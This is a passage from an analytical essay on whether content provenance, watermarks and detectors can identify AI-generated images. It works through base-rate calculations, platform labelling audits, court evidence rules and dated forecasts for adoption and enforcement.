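HTTPS also did not separate honest websites from dishonest ones, because phishing sites, which imitate real businesses to steal passwords, adopted it too. The share of phishing sites showing the browser's HTTPS padlock rose from 25% to 49% in the year to the third quarter of 2018, according to figures from the security company PhishLabs in Krebs on Security (2018). By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, and Google was preparing to drop the padlock from Chrome. Only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 study understood precisely what the icon meant, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023). A signed media record can give viewers more information than a padlock, since it can show whether an image came from a camera or an AI model. But someone can still put a false caption on a properly signed photograph,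 just as a phisher can get a valid certificate for a fake shop.

Even if signing became as common as HTTPS, unsigned pictures would be hard to interpret. Suppose that 1% of all pictures were fake, that 95% of genuine pictures carried a signed record, and that no fakes did. Only 17% of unsigned pictures would be fake, so a warning that they were fake would usually be wrong. If 99% of genuine pictures were signed, about half of the unsigned ones would be fake. Chrome's warning about unencrypted pages is always right because it is only about whether the page is encrypted, not who runs it.

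## When should we expect provenance or detection to work?

Signed records should work best where one organisation can reject files that lack them. Watermarks suit ordinary social media, where most people who post AI images have no reason to remove a mark. Detectors matter most against people who avoid marks altogether, but they also perform worst there. Much of this follows from the fact that viewers can infer little from a missing mark until nearly everything of one kind is marked.

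### What a missing mark tells a viewer

Take 1,000 images, of which 200 are AI-made. If 67% of the AI images carry a mark that survives and that the platform reads, as on the best platforms in Indicator's March audit, 134 get a label and 66 do not. The 66 sit among 866 unlabelled images, so an unlabelled image has a 7.6% chance of being AI-made. In general, if a share *p* of images is AI-made and a share *c* of those carries a surviving mark:

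chance that an unmarked image is AI-made = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *p*)

Among people who want to deceive, *c* is probably far lower, because they can choose a tool that adds no mark. If *c* is 5%, which is a guess, the chance is 19.2%, so the missing mark gives the viewer almost no information.

The sum works the other way round for signed photographs. Suppose that a share *g* of genuine images carries a signed record and that AI images never do:

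chance that an unsigned image is AI-made = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*))

If 1% of genuine images are signed, an unsigned image has a 20.2% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for any image picked at random. If 95% are signed, the chance is 83%. The table uses both formulas with *p* at 20%.

| Share that carries the mark | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made, if only AI images are marked | Chance that an unsigned image is AI-made, if only genuine images are signed |
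|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| 5% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.1% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 83.3% |

Signing half of all genuine images only doubles the odds that an unsigned image is AI-made. Raising the share from half to 95% multiplies those odds by another ten.

California plans to mark both AI-made and genuine media. If 67% of AI images and 67% of genuine ones carried a mark, an unmarked image would have a 20% chance of being AI-made, the same as if nothing had been marked. The marks would help people judge only the images that carried them.

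An average rate also doesn't show who is avoiding the marks. Suppose that 20 of the 200 AI images are meant to deceive, and that 5% of those carry a mark, compared with 67% of the other 180. An unmarked image is then less likely to be AI-made than a random one (8.9% against 20%), but slightly more likely to be a deceptive AI image (2.2% against 2%). A viewer who is reassured by a missing mark is therefore wrong about the deceptive images, which matter most.

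Real figures for *p* and *c* are scarce. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They judged 43 of 400 posts to be deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14. By the same reasoning, an unlabelled post in that sample had about a 7.5% chance of being a deepfake, compared with 10.8% for any post. The true figures are probably higher, because they counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation.

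Labelling some items makes unlabelled ones seem more credible. This implied truth effect persists even after researchers have explained the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), so a line of small print saying that labels are incomplete may not help much. Labels can also mislead people about the items that carry them. In the user study *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an AI label on an illustration made people less likely to believe a true claim beside it.

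### Four settings

Which tool to rely on depends on who controls the files and whether anyone is trying to avoid a mark.

| Setting | Main tool | In support | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chain, such as a news agency or insurer | Signed records | Fingerprints, human review | Medicine scanning, especially where payment depends on it |
| Ordinary social media posts | Watermarks, with signed records read at upload | Detectors, to pick posts for review | Software that refuses to copy banknotes |
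| Deception with unmarked tools | Detectors and human investigation | Signed originals for comparison | Hidden cigarette factories |
| Evidence in court | Signed records if they exist, otherwise custody evidence | Watermarks, several detectors together | Forged sales histories of HIV medicines |

#### A closed chain

An insurer can require customers to photograph a dented car in its own app, which signs the picture. The share of genuine photographs that are signed then depends largely on the insurer's rules. Suppose that 5% of claim photographs are fake and 99% of honest customers manage to use the app. Of 1,000 photographs, 50 fakes and about 10 genuine ones would arrive unsigned, so 84% of the unsigned ones would be fake. The insurer would then have good reason to send unsigned photographs to an investigator, but not to refuse them automatically, since the honest customers may just have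 old phones.

The calculation assumes that no fake carries a signature, but a fraudster can get one by photographing a screen or staging the damage. Altering the app should be harder. Young and colleagues, the Microsoft team, note that current phones can prove cryptographically that an app is running unmodified, which ordinary computers do much less well.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that signed records are most valuable when newsrooms, courts, election offices and similar bodies use them from end to end. It acknowledges that records can raise confidence in verified files without showing whether other files are authentic. This limit matters less to an insurer, which can ask for another photograph, than to a news agency that receives a stranger's only video of an explosion.

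Agencies also lose control of their own pictures once other people copy them. *Why Content Needs a Fingerprint, Not Just a Watermark*, from the DW Innovation team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, recommends a public registry of fingerprints. Editors could use it to find the original of a copy that has lost its signed record. CommonsDB, a registry of openly licensed works, held over 1.75 million entries by May 2026.

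The closest precedent for the insurer is Turkey's rule that pharmacies must report a sale to be paid for it. An insurer can also withhold payment from its customers, and it bears the loss if a fake gets through. News agencies have less power over strangers who send them footage, but they can require their own staff to sign theirs.

#### Ordinary posts

Someone who posts an AI picture of a cat in a spacesuit probably will not bother to remove a watermark. Signed records often disappear even when nobody tries to remove them, so identifying a file once it starts circulating should depend mostly on watermarks.

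Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this on 21 September 2026 by posting 17 images and videos, made with ten popular generators, on the same four platforms. Most of the marks were missing from the downloaded copies, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could read. Some platforms still used the marks before discarding them, and together the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram did best, labelling 14 of 17, and X did worst, labelling 7 of 17. With so few files, one generator can change a platform's rate by several percentage points.

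A watermark reader can be wrong too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians denied this. Google then updated the tool. Some of the images might have passed through an app that automatically retouches photographs with AI, which would mean the tool was right and the politicians were honestly mistaken. That explanation does not fit an earlier case, in which The Intercept (2026) asked Google's chatbot about one White House image several times. The chatbot first reported that the image carried Google's AI marks, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. Laboratory tests suggest that watermark readers almost never raise false alarms by accident, so these errors probably came from the software around the watermark.

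Detectors can help platforms choose which unmarked posts a person should look at. YouTube went further in May 2026 and introduced an internal detector that adds labels. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, creators can remove these labels, but not labels based on a more reliable signal. This seems sensible, because weaker evidence should be easier to overrule. But it has the same drawback as letting pharmacists override alerts, since a deceptive creator can remove the label as easily as an honest one.

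Experience with banknotes suggests only modest hopes for provenance and detection. The hidden watermark that scanners and image software look for probably discouraged casual copying but did not stop determined forgers.

#### Deception with unmarked tools

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home is like the owner of a hidden cigarette factory, who never joins the tracing system and so leaves no records in it. Young and colleagues call detectors the "main line of defense" in this case and a last resort in others.

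They speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Deliberate attacks can reduce the share of fakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. Detectors can be defended, at least against known attacks. When the Microsoft team trained a detector on doctored images, one kind of attack succeeded 2% of the time instead of 41%. The team also advises companies to limit the number of queries, admit only trusted partners and hide the confidence score, because a forger can use the score to check whether each change is helping.

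As a detector improves and people come to trust it more, the fakes it misses do more harm. A newsroom that has seen a tool work a hundred times may publish a fake picture that the tool misses.

Watermarks still catch a few careless deceivers. In the summer of 2026, a hoax photograph of the American senator Mitch McConnell spread online after he had gone to hospital. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Google's watermark survived screenshots and reposting on several platforms, and exposed the picture as a fake. One case cannot show how often this happens, and hoaxes without a watermark are harder to debunk, so they are less likely to lead to such a story.

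As with hidden factories, investigators have to look beyond the file to the account that posted it, other accounts that behave the same way, and the earliest copy. If a politician's office signs everything it releases, checkers can also compare a suspect file with those releases.

#### Evidence in court

A court has time, expert witnesses and the power to demand the original file or the phone that recorded it. Susser and colleagues think courts are one of the few places that can handle a watermark's statistical evidence, because lawyers have to explain it, experts can dispute it, and a judge oversees the argument.

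*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) calls signed records necessary but not sufficient wherever an opponent can strip or replace them. They are not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong for now, because nearly all honest witnesses still have unsigned photographs. A court that required a signature would throw out mostly genuine evidence.

An expert who looks for a watermark also needs to know when the company started adding one. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, collected 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X in the week after its launch. X had removed every signed record. OpenAI's reader found a watermark in 36 of the images. All 36 were posted on or after 25 April 2026, four days after the launch and almost a month before OpenAI announced that it was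 using the watermark. The reader found no watermark in 19 of the 55 images posted from that date on, perhaps because people were still posting older images. It also found none in 200 genuine photographs.

Ali then tested what happens if a court requires several tools to agree. The tools were the watermark reader and four detectors, one of them a commercial service from Hive.

| Rule for calling an image AI-made | AI images caught | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
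|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five tools flags it | 98% | 28% |
| At least two flag it | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three flag it | 69% | 0% |
| Hive's detector alone flags it | 84% | 0% |

In the imaginary small-claims court with 1,000 photographs, 50 of them fake, the two-tool rule would catch about 46 fakes and wrongly flag 19 genuine photographs, so 71% of its flags would be right. The three-tool rule would catch about 35 fakes and might raise no false alarms. But no false alarms in 200 photographs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.8%, or 17 wrongly flagged photographs in this court.

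Requiring tools to agree is a sound principle, and Ali points out that Scottish criminal law already requires two independent sources for crucial facts. But Hive's detector alone did about as well here, so the rule is most useful when a court does not know which detector to trust. The genuine photographs date from 2004 to 2014, and modern phones process pictures much more heavily, which could raise the false alarm rate.

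A detector's failure to flag a video is only weak evidence that the video is genuine, so detectors do little for someone whose real video an opponent dismisses as AI-made. Lawyers call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". The best way to show that the video is genuine is usually with evidence from outside the file, such as the phone that recorded it, a second recording or the platform's upload log. Similarly, Gilead's own list of distributors exposed the forged supply histories of HIV medicines.

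### Signing, detecting or both

People who disagree about provenance and detection often have different settings in mind. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media" instead of pursuing AI disclosure, and connects the idea with C2PA's signed records. Young and colleagues also call "certifying reality itself" a priority, because they expect synthetic media to outgrow authentic media. The best argument for this view is that signing a photograph gets no harder as AI generators improve, while detecting their output probably does. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, says labels should show where something came from and let people judge whether it is true, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

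The table of missing marks shows why this position is weak on open platforms. Signing genuine media reveals little about unsigned files until nearly everyone signs theirs, and by then honest witnesses without a suitable camera come under suspicion. Young and colleagues raise this danger themselves. Mosseri's proposal would also suit Instagram by shifting work from platforms to camera makers.

The great advantage of detection is that it needs nobody's cooperation. Hive's detector caught 84% of Ali's images, though none had signed records and 82% had no readable watermark. The generator was not new to the detector, so images from a new generator might escape more often. The audits that Jabarian and Imas propose would let buyers rely on the good tools. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes detectors of unmarked content as having only limited success, while it considers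 watermarks and metadata useful even though people can remove them.

Most researchers who have compared the methods want to combine them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley who did not work on the Microsoft study, said that deceiving the public would be "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted its plan. He expected a good share of misleading content to disappear, even though skilled people and governments would get round the plan. Fábrega and colleagues agree that no single tool is enough. They add that AI firms may not act unprompted, because they have little commercial reason to mark their output and may fear losing users. OpenAI reportedly decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text partly for that reason. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that governments may have to drive adoption and arrange independent tests.

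Combining tools is generally the right approach, but the rule for combining their results matters as much as the tools themselves. An insurer with time to investigate can act on a flag from any one tool and accept the extra false alarms. A platform that automatically labels a billion posts should wait until at least two tools agree, although it will then miss more fakes.

### Expectations to check

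The table lists what the older systems suggest will happen next, with dates when readers can check whether the comparison was useful. The percentages in the last column are judgements, not calculations.

| Matter | Expectation | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption by AI companies | At least 90% of test files from the ten most popular generators carry a readable mark | End of 2027 | 75% |
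| Adoption by camera and phone makers | Fewer than half of the genuine photographs newly posted on large platforms arrive with a signed record | End of 2029 | 90% |
| Platform labelling | Large platforms label 75% to 90% of unaltered AI files in an upload test | End of 2027 | 60% |
| Displacement | The labelling rate for deepfakes on sensitive subjects stays at least 20 percentage points below the rate in upload tests | End of 2027 | 75% |
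| False alarms | No image detector, in an independent test on circulating images, catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of genuine photographs | End of 2027 | 80% |
| Penalties | No large AI company has paid a fine under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | End of 2027 | 85% |

AI companies will probably adopt marking quickly because there are few of them and software is easy to change. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried a mark that standard tools could read, more than two months before the EU deadline for existing systems.

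Cameras will take longer. If every phone made from January 2028 signed its pictures and people replaced their phones every four years, half of all phones would sign by the start of 2030. The real share should be lower, because California's rule does not apply in every country and allows for technical limits. The five years that HTTPS took are a poor guide here, because website owners could adopt it without replacing their sites.

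Platform labelling should rise, partly because California will require platforms to read marks from January 2027. European pharmacies are also an encouraging precedent, since they raised the share of packs they scanned from 74% to 90% in a little over two years. Platforms start from 61% in the September test and need only change software, so their rate seems likely to rise somewhat faster. The pressure is weaker in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society but lists clear labels on deepfakes only as one option.

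The forecast that deceivers will move to unmarked tools needs the most care. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' two tests, platforms labelled 61% of plain uploads but only 33% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects. Deceivers moving to unmarked tools could explain the gap, but so could old posts, since the sample went back to August 2023, before many generators added marks. Someone therefore needs to record which fakes carry marks before California's rules for platforms and download sites begin on 1 January. The EU never collected such a baseline for medicines. The researchers have published their annotations, and repeating their searches on recent posts would be an easy way to start.

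The false alarm forecast could be wrong because AI models are improving quickly, and general-purpose models already beat most purpose-built detectors. It is also hard to test. An auditor would need to check about 3,000 genuine photographs without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and most tests so far have used only a few hundred. European medicine scanning, a much simpler check, was still missing its 0.05% target after nearly seven years.

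The first American warning letter to a wholesaler came four years after the duty to pass on sales records began. The European authorities will probably also start gently, with requests for information and orders to correct faults. A quick fine for a large company or a Chinese-style campaign against individual accounts would be good evidence against this part of the comparison.
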